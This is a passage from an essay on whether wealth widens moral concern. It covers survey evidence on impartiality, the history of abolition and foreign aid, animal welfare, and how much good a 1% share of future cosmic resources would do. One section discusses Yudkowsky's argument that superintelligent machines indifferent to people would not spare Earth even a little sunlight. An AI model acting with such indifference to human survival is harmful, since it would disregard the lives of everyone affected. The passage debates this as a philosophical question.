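*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) measured impartiality more directly. Interviewers asked roughly 64,000 people in 60 countries to imagine dividing $1,000, adjusted for local incomes, between two people with the same standard of living. One was closer to the respondent, such as a relative, friend, neighbour or person of the same religion, and the other was a stranger from the same country. Another question asked them to divide the money between a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world. Respondents couldn't keep any of the money.

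On average, the more distant person got 37%. The researchers show that if money benefits people in line with the logarithm in Ruth's formula, the split matches the weights a respondent gives to the two people. A 63–37 split then means that he counts the more distant person's interests about 59% as much as the closer person's (37 divided by 63). About a quarter of respondents always divided the money equally.

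People in richer countries were no more impartial. National income had a correlation of −0.24 with the share given to the more distant person, which could perhaps be due to chance. The negative correlation came entirely from choices between people in the same country, where it was −0.43. It was −0.01 for choices between compatriots and foreigners, although western Europeans did treat foreigners unusually equally. Ethiopians gave the more distant person about 46% and the Chinese about 26%. Within countries, people with higher incomes were also slightly less impartial.

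Young people were more impartial than old people, as Inglehart would expect, but the gap was about as large in poor countries as in rich ones. He had argued that generations differ only where the young grew up in greater security, which can't explain an age gap that appears everywhere.

Experience of democracy may matter more than wealth. People who had spent more of their lives under democratic government were more impartial than others in the same country. Migrants from more democratic countries were also more impartial than other migrants to the same place. But the researchers concluded that about 7% of respondents had answered the wrong way round, and reversed their answers. Without that correction, the effect of having lived longer under democracy is not statistically significant.

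The survey challenges the argument from abundance for reasons that have little to do with national income. Respondents gave up nothing by treating the two people equally, yet most favoured the person closer to them. When interviewers asked some of them to do what was morally right, the closer person's share fell by only 0.6 percentage points. Many people evidently think they ought to favour those close to them. The questions were hypothetical, however, and both recipients were equally well off, so people might treat a starving stranger differently.

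### Who counts at all

The money questions leave out animals, criminals and nature. In *Moral Expansiveness Around the World*, Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2022) asked 6,665 people at universities in 36 countries to place 30 kinds of being on a diagram of nested circles, including relatives, members of other groups, villains, apes and trees. Each being scored 3 points in the innermost circle and none outside the outermost, so the total could range from 0 to 90, and the average was 46.

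National income, overall prosperity, level of democracy and murder rate made no detectable difference to how widely people extended moral concern. If safety widened moral concern in any simple way, the murder rate should have mattered. Within countries, people who trusted others more showed slightly wider concern, and those who saw a wide gap between rich and poor showed slightly narrower concern. Kirkland and colleagues suggest that inequality may narrow people's concern by damaging trust, but they note that concern for others could equally make people more trusting.

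Their participants were mostly students, who tend to come from safer homes than other people in their country, especially in poor countries. The study may have missed the effects of real hardship, but it still counts against the idea that greater national wealth widens concern among people who are already fairly secure. Trust is also fragile. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Webinar on April 08. Trust in a Changing World* (2026), trust in institutions has fallen sharply worldwide, while people's trust in one another has risen in some places and fallen in others.

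### From publics to controllers

Surveys describe millions of ordinary people, but only a few people may control the future. Differences between countries account for only about 8% of the variation in moral concern between individuals in the survey by Cappelen and colleagues, and about 4% in Kirkland's. Some of the rest is measurement error, but much of it must be real. So a secure society could still put a very partial person in charge, and people who win power are unlikely to be typical of their society.

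People also change their values under pressures that those who control the future would not face. Forethought cites the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890 after the American government had pressed the church to end the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Forethought suggests that much of the modern agreement on liberal values may have similar causes, such as the need to trade and keep the peace, or the economic success of liberal societies. A ruler who needed neither trading partners nor workers would have no such reason to adopt these values. Economic success would also do less to spread them once human work had lost its economic value.

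Inglehart's theory gives reason to doubt Seth Herd's expectation that a secure ruler would improve over the centuries. If people form their values in youth, a ruler who fought his way to the top would keep the outlook he had when he still had rivals to fear. Values in the surveys change largely because older generations die and younger ones, who grew up in easier conditions, replace them. If technology let the first controllers live for thousands of years, no younger generation would replace them.

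## Did economic growth widen the circle of moral concern?

Surveys of values go back only about fifty years, but some of the biggest changes in whose interests people take seriously are much older. In 1750 few Europeans publicly objected to slavery, hardly any women could vote, and almost no law protected animals from cruelty. By 2000 all three had changed in the countries that industrialised first, where the average person had also become more than ten times richer. Philosophers call the set of beings whose interests a society takes into account its moral circle. If wealth widened the circle, further wealth might widen it again to include the animals and future beings that those who control the future could otherwise neglect.

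### Getting richer and being rich

The economist Benjamin Friedman (2005), in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, argues that when living standards rise for most citizens, societies usually become more tolerant, fairer and more democratic. When living standards stagnate, societies make little progress on any of these and often slip back. He thinks the direction of change matters more than the level of income, and warns that a rich country can turn intolerant once enough of its people stop feeling that they are getting ahead. He reasons that people judge how well off they are partly by looking at others and partly by remembering how they used to live, so a woman who earns much more than she did ten years ago minds less if an immigrant family down the street is catching up with her.

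Noticeable economic growth can't last long by the standards of the long-term future. An economy that grew by 2% a year would be 10^20 times larger after about 2,300 years, and Bostrom and colleagues estimate that no more than 10^20 stars are reachable. So even if Friedman is right, his mechanism would stop working early in a future that might last millions of years. Controllers who had already taken everything within reach would be immensely rich but would never get richer, and in his theory stagnation turns people against outsiders.

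The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, put more weight on the conditions people live in than on whether those conditions are improving. Some water fleas grow spines and helmets only if they detect predators' chemicals in the water as they develop. Buchanan and Powell think hostility to outsiders is a similar response to threats. People who grow up amid disease, violence and competition for scarce resources tend to develop a morality that covers only their own group, while people who grow up without these threats can learn to include others. They call inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning it is likely to spread and last only where people have escaped harsh conditions.

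They think safety makes room for inclusive morality, which also needs things such as trade with strangers, free speech and a public that can read. They also think people's preference for their own group varies less with circumstances than their hostility to outsiders does. Safety could therefore end a great deal of hatred and still leave people spending nearly everything on their own group. It also matters whether people believe they are safe, and leaders sometimes gain by convincing them that they are not.

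### Britain and the slave trade

British ships carried more than three million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. Most of these voyages took place in the eighteenth century, when Britain and the Netherlands were probably the richest countries in the world. The trade needed ships, insurance and investors who could wait a year or more for their money. Rich commercial societies had all three, so growing wealth enlarged the slave trade for more than a century.

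Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and abolished slavery in most British colonies in 1833. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain did this once its sugar colonies were in decline and its industrialists no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher disputed this in *Econocide* (1977), using trade records to show that the colonies were still prospering in 1807 and made up a larger share of Britain's trade than before the American Revolution. Most historians now accept that the slave trade was still profitable when Britain gave it up.

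Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income each year for sixty years, through naval patrols, lost business and higher sugar prices. Britain's average income was then lower than India's is today.

Buchanan and Powell attribute the success of the British campaign against the slave trade to skilful persuasion in favourable conditions. The British were safer, richer and more literate than before. Freed Africans wrote books and gave speeches, which discredited the claim that Africans could not reason. Campaigners also supplied clergymen with ready-made sermons. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the trade.

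Most of the signers owned no slaves, and abolition was likely to cost them little more than a higher price for sugar. This fits the argument from abundance, because they acted on a concern for strangers when doing so would cost them little. American cotton planters, by contrast, became much richer in the decades before 1860, while southern states made it harder for owners to free anyone. A defender of the argument can reply that the planters were not secure, since they feared revolt and their fortunes consisted largely of the people they would have had to free. That is a fair reply, but anyone who makes it accepts that getting richer did not soften the planters.

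The Dutch are a better comparison because they were also rich, commercial and unusually literate, but they never produced a mass movement against slavery. They gave up the slave trade in 1814 under British pressure and did not free the people enslaved in their Caribbean colonies until 1863, thirty years after Britain's law. Wealth and safety may have helped the British campaigners, but they can't explain why Britain had so many of them.

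### Votes, welfare and hard times

In 1900 the governments of today's rich countries typically spent less than 1% of national income on pensions, health care and help for the poor, according to Peter Lindert's *Growing Public* (2004). By 1980 they spent about 20%. This is the best evidence that societies share more of their income as they grow richer.

But much of this money pays for pensions and medical care that the taxpayers themselves expect to use. The spending also grew after poorer people gained the vote, which elites may have granted partly because they feared revolt. Even a rich and safe country can exclude people for a long time. Switzerland stayed out of both world wars and was one of the richest countries in Europe, yet in 1959 two-thirds of the men who voted refused to let women vote in national elections, and a majority agreed only in 1971.

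Friedman tests his theory mainly by comparing good and bad times within one country. After adjusting for inflation, the average worker in American business earned 16% less a week in 2004 than thirty-odd years earlier. He links the stagnation that lasted until the mid-1990s to hostility towards immigrants, the retreat from affirmative action, the growth of armed militias and a vindictive tone in the debate over welfare. He thinks much of this eased once ordinary incomes began to rise again.

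Later American history fits Friedman's theory less well. The typical household had a lower income in 2014 than in 1999, but Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 60% in 2015. Incomes then grew quickly until 2019, while the politics of immigration became harsher. He also expected continued growth to eventually bring the Chinese more political freedom. Their average income has since risen about fourfold, but in 2018 China abolished the limit on how many terms its president can serve.

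The Great Depression had opposite effects in Germany and the United States. In Germany, the Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, as millions lost their jobs. In the United States, Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal introduced old-age pensions, unemployment insurance and a minimum wage. Friedman's book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* treats the New Deal as an exception. In a review with the same title, Wilkinson praised the book's scholarship but complained of "theoretical fragility".

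The New Deal also excluded many people. The Social Security Act of 1935 left out farm and domestic workers, a group that included about two-thirds of Black workers. During the same decade, officials pressed hundreds of thousands of Mexicans and Mexican Americans to leave the country. The Depression made Americans more generous to one another but not kinder to outsiders, which matches the later finding that people who come of age in recessions want more help for the poor and less immigration.

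Friedman also compares countries. According to a review published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, he reports that in an average country in the late twentieth century, income per person fell by 1.4% in years with a military coup and rose by 1.4% in years when power changed hands constitutionally. However, a coup can frighten investors and close factories, so it may have caused part of the fall in income.

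### Sixty years of foreign aid

Economists call something a "luxury good" if people spend a growing share of their income on it as they get richer, as they often do with foreign holidays. Buchanan and Powell use the term more loosely, and a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found it a strange one for what they mean. If concern for strangers were a luxury good in the economists' sense, rich countries would have given a rising share of their income to poor ones.

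Foreign aid is a good test because taxpayers can't free-ride and the recipients are foreigners who can't vote for the governments that help them. Our World in Data (2025) reports that aid from the main donor countries, adjusted for inflation, rose from $39 billion in 1960 to $213 billion, while its share of their income fell. The newest figures are in the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) and *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026).

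| Year | Aid as a share of donors' national income |
|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.49% |
| 2000 | 0.21% |
| 2023 | 0.37% |
| 2024 | 0.34% |
| 2025 (preliminary) | 0.26% |
| 2026 (projected) | 0.23% |
| 2028 (projected) | 0.21% |

In 2018 the OECD changed how it counts loans, but this makes little difference to the totals. By the older method, which it still uses for projections, the 2025 figure is 0.25%.

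The typical donor country's income per person is about four times what it was in 1960, according to the Center for Global Development, a research group in Washington. If such a country gave the average share of its income then and now, its aid rose from about $50 per resident to about $110. Ruth would have given a rapidly growing share and Tom would have kept giving 0.49%, but the average share given by rich countries fell.

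Most poor countries have grown too and may need less help now. That could justify some of the long decline in aid, but not the latest cuts. Aid fell by 23.1% in 2025, the largest drop on record, although the donors' economies grew by 1.7%. Direct aid to the least developed countries fell by about a quarter. The OECD calculates that aid would rise by 4.4% by 2028 if donors kept giving the same share of income as in 2025, but it expects aid to fall by 9.9%.

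Aid has depended more on politics than on wealth. American aid peaked at about 0.6% of national income in 1963, at the height of the Cold War, and fell to its lowest point, 0.085%, in 1997, according to IndexMundi's *United States*. By then the Soviet Union had been gone for six years and the American economy was booming, so the country had rarely been richer or safer. Norway's aid rose from 0.12% in 1960 to 1.17% in 1990, according to IndexMundi's *Norway*, and is still about 1%. *Six decades of ODA* (Ahmad, Bosch and colleagues, 2020) likewise concludes that economic growth has not been the main driver of aid, and suggests that political will and public support matter more.

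Fear might explain the recent aid cuts, since the OECD lists international tension and pressure for more defence spending among the reasons for them. Donor governments and European Union institutions together gave Ukraine more in 2025 than they gave all the least developed countries. But the countries most exposed to Russia did not cut the most. Norway and Sweden increased their total aid and Estonia cut its aid by only 2%, while the United States, which is much harder to invade, cut by 57% and accounted for three-quarters of the worldwide fall. Buchanan and Powell could answer that people react to the threats they believe they face, though that makes their theory harder to test.

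Not all of this money reaches poor countries. Donors spent $23 billion of their 2025 aid, about 13%, on refugees in their own countries. In 1981 they promised to aim to give at least 0.15% of their income to the poorest countries, but in 2022 only Luxembourg, Sweden and Norway did so, according to Our World in Data's *Most OECD countries fail to reach the UN's target for aid*. Even counting all aid, donors give 0.26% of their income, about a seventh of the share of national income that Britain spent on suppressing the slave trade.

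### Meat and welfare laws

Economic growth has so far mostly expanded factory farming, whereas Bostrom and colleagues' imaginary planner turned against it once her country was rich enough. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 they supplied over 70 billion land animals a year for slaughter, according to Forethought. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization reports that the world produces about five times as much meat as in 1961. Over the same period, meat consumption in China rose from less than 5 kilograms per person a year to more than 60.

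People buy more meat as soon as they can afford it, and producers compete to make it cheaply by keeping large numbers of animals indoors. The shift towards chicken has made this worse for animals, because it takes more than a hundred chickens to supply as much meat as one beef cow.

Rich countries have also passed most of the laws that protect farm animals. Britain banned cruelty to cattle in 1822. The European Union banned the barest cages for hens from 2012, though it still allows larger ones that give each hen 750 square centimetres, slightly more than a sheet of A4 paper. In 2018 about 63% of Californian voters approved a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces. In 2021 the European Commission promised that by 2023 it would propose a ban on all cages, but it missed that deadline.

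These laws show that voters in rich countries care somewhat about animals, and that this affects what farmers may do when the cost is small. The laws cover the worst conditions for some animals, but the total number of animals on factory farms has kept growing. Meat consumption has levelled off or begun to fall in a few very rich countries, including Germany, so the planner's change of heart may still come. But people in such countries could already pay for much better treatment with a small part of their income, and most still buy the cheaper meat.

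India is an exception. Its people have grown several times richer since 1961 but still eat only a few kilograms of meat a year each, largely because of religion and custom. Buchanan and Powell doubt that vegetarianism in Asian religions always reflects concern for animals, since some believers avoid meat to escape the cycle of rebirth. Animals benefit from India's low meat consumption whatever the motive, but national wealth had little to do with it.

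### Other explanations of moral progress

Excluded people have often won their own inclusion. Enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791, and a large revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831 helped persuade the British Parliament to end slavery. Women organised for the vote, and workers went on strike for it. Growth may have helped them by gathering workers in cities and making their labour more valuable. If so, it widened the circle by giving outsiders power, even if richer insiders became no kinder.

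Religion inspired many abolitionists, especially the Quakers, a small Christian group that turned against slavery early. But slave owners quoted the Bible to defend slavery. Buchanan and Powell point out that religious belief has supported both moral progress and moral decline, and they conclude that other conditions must help determine which it supports.

Literacy does not reliably widen moral concern either. Printing let campaigners reach the public, and some scholars think novels taught readers to sympathise with people unlike themselves. But Germans were among the best-educated people in the world when many of them voted for the Nazis and read Nazi newspapers.

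Trade gives people a reason to treat strangers fairly. Buchanan and Powell cite experiments by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, who had people in many societies divide money with a stranger. People from communities that bought and sold a lot in markets made much fairer offers than people from other communities. But merchants treated enslaved Africans as goods, and people who buy and sell animals now treat them the same way. Trade encourages people to respect their trading partners, which doesn't help beings with nothing to sell.

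Some of the apparent progress may also come from judging the past by present standards. Forethought points out that people get their values largely from their society, so any society will tend to see history as a movement towards its own views. If China had industrialised first, for example, modern values might be less individualistic, and people might call that progress. A total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness in the world as possible, could instead regard the shift to small families as an enormous loss. Forethought reckons that the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman.

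This is a good reason to distrust general claims of moral progress, but it doesn't make it a matter of taste whether ending slavery was progress. Enslaved people objected to slavery at the time, without relying on modern values.

Animals can't petition or strike. Buchanan and Powell find the progress in their treatment especially encouraging because outsiders led it, which shows that people can take up the cause of beings who can't demand anything. But while outsiders have campaigned for two centuries, the number of animals on factory farms has grown from none to tens of billions. People not yet born can't campaign for themselves either, and Forethought adds that people may one day create digital minds and could design them never to complain about their servitude.

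## How much good would a small share do?

Suppose the controllers give 1% of everything to others and keep the rest. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* estimates that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, with about 10^22 stars, a hundred times Bostrom and colleagues' highest estimate. One per cent would be 200 million galaxies. Such a future could be nearly perfect or almost entirely wasted, depending on how its value grows with the number of good lives in it.

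### Two ways of counting

On one view, once everyone alive lives well, the future is about as good as it can be, and extra people in distant galaxies add little. Suppose ten billion people are alive and each gets a whole star, which is far more than anyone could use. That takes 10^10 stars, and the controllers' 1% is 10^20, ten billion times as many. One part in a trillion of the total would be enough.

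On the other view, value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, so 1% of the stars yields 1% of the possible value. The rest depends on what the controllers do with the stars they keep. They might do a lot of good by filling their galaxies with happy copies of themselves, but none by collecting galaxies and leaving them empty. The table gives the value of the whole future as a share of the best one possible.

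| Good done by each star the controllers keep, compared with each star they give | If value levels off | If value is proportional |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 100% | 1% |
| A hundredth as much | About 100% | 2% |
| Half as much | About 100% | 50.5% |

Raising the gift from 1% to 2% would change almost nothing on the first view, but on the second it would double the value of the future if the controllers' own stars do no good.

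On one intermediate view, every tenfold increase in good lives adds the same amount of value. Going from one star to all 10^22 would then take 22 tenfold steps, and 1% of the stars would cover 20 of them, so the future would be about 91% as good as possible.

Proportional value implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of what Forethought calls common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live free and very happy lives in and around our solar system. Most people would choose the guarantee, which is a good reason to think that value levels off.

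However, this depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, then everything humans do adds only a tiny amount to a huge total. Any smooth curve is almost straight over such a short stretch, so 1% of the resources would again do about 1% of the good. A small share is nearly enough only if the limit applies to the difference that humans make, whatever happens elsewhere. Forethought finds that kind of limit odd, and thinks most plausible moral views make a near-best future hard to reach.

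Averaging the two views would suggest that a 1% gift achieves about half of what is possible, but this treats the best possible future as equally important on both views, however large the universe is. In the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, in any choice about a fixed number of lives, that discovery should have led people to give the proportional view less than a billionth of the weight they gave it before. Forethought calls that absurd and prefers methods that give the proportional view more influence. If Forethought is right, someone unsure which view is correct should worry about the other 99%.

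### Why Christiano thought 1% might be enough

Christiano wrote in 2013 that altruists would create most of the future's value even with 1% of its resources, assuming that value is proportional to resources. He reasoned that altruists should do at least as much good with their share as anyone else, since they could always copy what others were doing if it worked better. He also expected them to do much more, because people who care only about themselves will make the world pleasant for themselves but have no reason to fill it with as many happy people as it could support, or to make sure that the minds they create enjoy being alive. Most resources might go to machines that feel nothing, or to minds that want to survive but have no joy. He admitted that this part of his argument was mostly "vague hand-waving".

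His claim is weaker than it sounds. For 1% of the resources to create more than half of the value, each star the controllers keep must do less than a ninety-ninth as much good as each star they give away. The future is then worth less than 2% of what it would be if they gave every star away. If the stars they keep do half as much good as the ones they give away, the altruists create only about 2% of the value, but the future is more than 25 times as valuable. So if the altruists' share of resources stays at 1%, they create a larger fraction of the value only when the future is worth less overall.

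### Generous spending on the wrong thing

The gift also has to go to the right things. Forethought defines a near-best future as one at least 90% as good as the best humanity could realistically achieve, and compares it to a small island that a ship is unlikely to reach unless the crew steers for it.

Today, donors can disagree about what makes a life good and still fund the same clinic, because health helps with almost anything a person might value. They will disagree much more once they can design new kinds of beings. A controller who thinks only pleasure matters might fill her 200 million galaxies with minds in permanent bliss that know nothing and love nobody. She has wasted nearly all of her galaxies if knowledge and friendship are what matter. But if she is right, a controller who creates rich human lives full of effort and achievement has wasted most of his.

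Forethought uses a model to illustrate how one mistake can spoil a future. The model multiplies several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 averages 0.78, but the product of its scores is 0.02. With five factors drawn at random, the average future is worth about 0.03, and even one in the top quarter may be worth no more than that. The model is only an illustration, and its result depends on multiplying the scores. If they were added, one bad score among six could lower the total by at most a sixth of its maximum.

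Whether the target is narrow also depends on how much better the best uses of resources are than ordinary ones. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers the extreme claim that they are more than a thousand times better, without accepting or rejecting it. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. But suppose you could choose between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, with ten years that are neither good nor bad otherwise. Most people would probably take the guarantee, which suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known. Our imaginations may be too limited for this to prove much.

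Christiano's claim and the narrow target therefore both depend on how much better the best uses of resources are than other uses, which is unknown. If the best uses of a star are hundreds of times better than others, altruists who find them could create most of the value with 1% of the resources, but altruists who miss them would achieve little more than selfish people do. If the differences are small, altruists' mistakes matter less, and so does their contribution.

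People can hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought points out that almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors makes cars reliably because it is trying to. Controllers could succeed in the same way if they wanted to do whatever is best and were willing to change their minds about what that is. Few donors today are like this. Someone devoted to her old college, or to spreading her faith to every planet, would probably not drop that cause on learning that another did more good.

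A small share could also grow through trade. Forethought imagines a majority who think a common-sense utopia is about as good as the future can get, and a small group who want as many good lives as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other 20 billion or so galaxies to the small group, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Altruists who started with 1% might end up with almost everything. But this bargain works only with people whose wants level off. Victor's don't, so he would demand a lot in return for his galaxies.

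### Would controllers spare even the sunlight?

If value levels off, almost any gift would be enough, and the remaining question is whether the controllers would give anything at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, considered a very small gift in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He was answering people who think superintelligent machines would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large.

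The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Machines that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only that fraction of the light. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his wealth is $77. Yudkowsky says that Arnault would refuse a request for $77, and that the machines would likewise refuse to leave the gap. Arnault could certainly spend $77 on something he wanted, but he would do so almost entirely because he wanted it, not because he had $170 billion.

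Yudkowsky's argument is about machines that don't care about people at all, so their ε in Ruth's formula is exactly zero. It also applies to a human ruler who cared about nobody, since he would not spare the sunlight however rich he was. But most people care at least slightly whether billions of others live or die, so the low price matters to them. Even Victor, who gets twice as much from a dollar spent on galaxies as from a dollar spent on strangers, would leave the gap if sunlight kept people alive at less than half the ordinary price.

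Several readers objected to the choice of Arnault. One pointed out that he has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so a prediction that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another put his gifts at about $100 million, more than a million times the $77. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that Arnault chooses his own causes, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that a stranger with a different request still gets nothing. The same concern applies to human controllers, since a ruler who gives away 1% may give none of it to the beings who need it most.

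Another reply was that people on Earth would be asking only to keep what they already have. A ruler who refused to buy a stranger a house might still be unwilling to knock down the one the stranger lives in. Arnault also couldn't give everyone $77, because that would cost over $600 billion, whereas a ruler would need to spare only one Earth. One reader doubted that this would help, noting that humans have driven many harmless species to extinction and kept only small areas of land for the rest, mostly for human pleasure.

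Human controllers would probably treat the people of Earth better than that, since those people would include their friends and relatives. But the reply is only about letting existing people keep their sunlight, so it gives no reason to expect help for future people or digital minds in other galaxies. On the proportional view, nearly all the possible value is in those galaxies.

A controller with weak concern for people may also give only the help that takes the fewest resources. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, would keep everyone alive. A controller who wanted only to keep people alive could do that and use the planet for something else.

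The giving records of the very rich suggest that most people who controlled the future would give something. If they gave only 0.03%, the share that Larry Page has given so far, they would give six million galaxies. Among many controllers, a few would probably give far more. With a sole ruler, the outcome would depend on whether that one person cared about others at all.

### When a small share does harm

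A small share spent on doing harm could matter too. MacAskill argues that people often do good for its own sake but rarely do evil that way. A nurse may care for a stranger just to help him, whereas slave traders wanted money and factory farmers want to sell cheap meat. If controllers could get what they wanted without hurting anyone, most of the harm should disappear and the deliberate good should remain. Forethought likewise expects some future people to try to do as much good as possible, and far fewer, though not zero, to try to do as much harm as possible.

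Jacy Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, interprets the same evidence more warily. Factory farming and the suffering of wild animals are arguably the largest sources of misery today, and nobody set out to cause either. That supports MacAskill's view of people's motives, but it also suggests that motives matter less than he hopes. People could also reduce both kinds of suffering and mostly choose not to. Anthis also warns of sadistic rulers and lists other reasons why people with advanced technology might create suffering, including entertainment, experiments, revenge and religious punishment. Anthis scored the arguments for and against a good future and added up the scores in several ways. About 70% of the totals were negative, most of them weakly, and almost none were strongly positive. The scores are personal guesses, and Anthis warns readers to treat them with great caution.

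The good a small share would do depends heavily on how bad suffering is compared with how good happiness is. Suppose the controllers give 1% of their resources to good causes, somebody spends 0.01% on cruelty, and the rest has no effect. If suffering is as bad as happiness is good, for the same resources, the cruelty cancels 1% of the good. If suffering is 100 times as bad, the cruelty cancels all of it. People's worst pain seems much more intense than their greatest pleasure, but Forethought thinks this may be an accident of evolution. An animal can lose all its chances of having offspring in a minute but can't gain as much in that time, so intense pain was more useful than intense joy. Other kinds of minds might be capable of joy as intense as the worst human pain.

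Harm is a bigger problem for the view that value levels off, on which a tiny gift was enough, than for the other views. Suppose the controllers' 1% creates 10^20 happy star systems, and one other star system is full of suffering. If we subtract the bad from the good before value levels off, the one miserable system hardly counts. But Forethought finds it more natural to let good and bad level off separately and then compare them. Since one happy star system already achieves more than half of the possible good, one miserable star system should produce more than half of the possible bad, and the future loses more than half its value. Subtracting first also has a strange result. If a million miserable galaxies exactly balanced the happy ones, the future would be no better than extinction, yet adding a single happy star system would make it nearly perfect.

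Threats can lead to cruelty even if nobody wants cruelty for its own sake. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. The threat works only because Bob cares, so the most compassionate people in control are the easiest to extort. Bob can give in, which leaves him less to do good with, or refuse and risk Alice carrying out the threat. He is also less likely than Alice to make such threats, so he could lose most of what he has even if nobody ever carried one out.

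Threats often work without anyone carrying them out, and Anthis suggests that people could discourage them by committing in advance never to give in. But Forethought isn't sure that rival powers would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. It says it has not studied the problem closely, and that researchers publish little about it because learning about threats can make them more likely.

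A sole ruler would have nobody to threaten him, so threats are a drawback of dividing power among many controllers. Dividing power is otherwise safer, and it lets the controllers fund the common good together.
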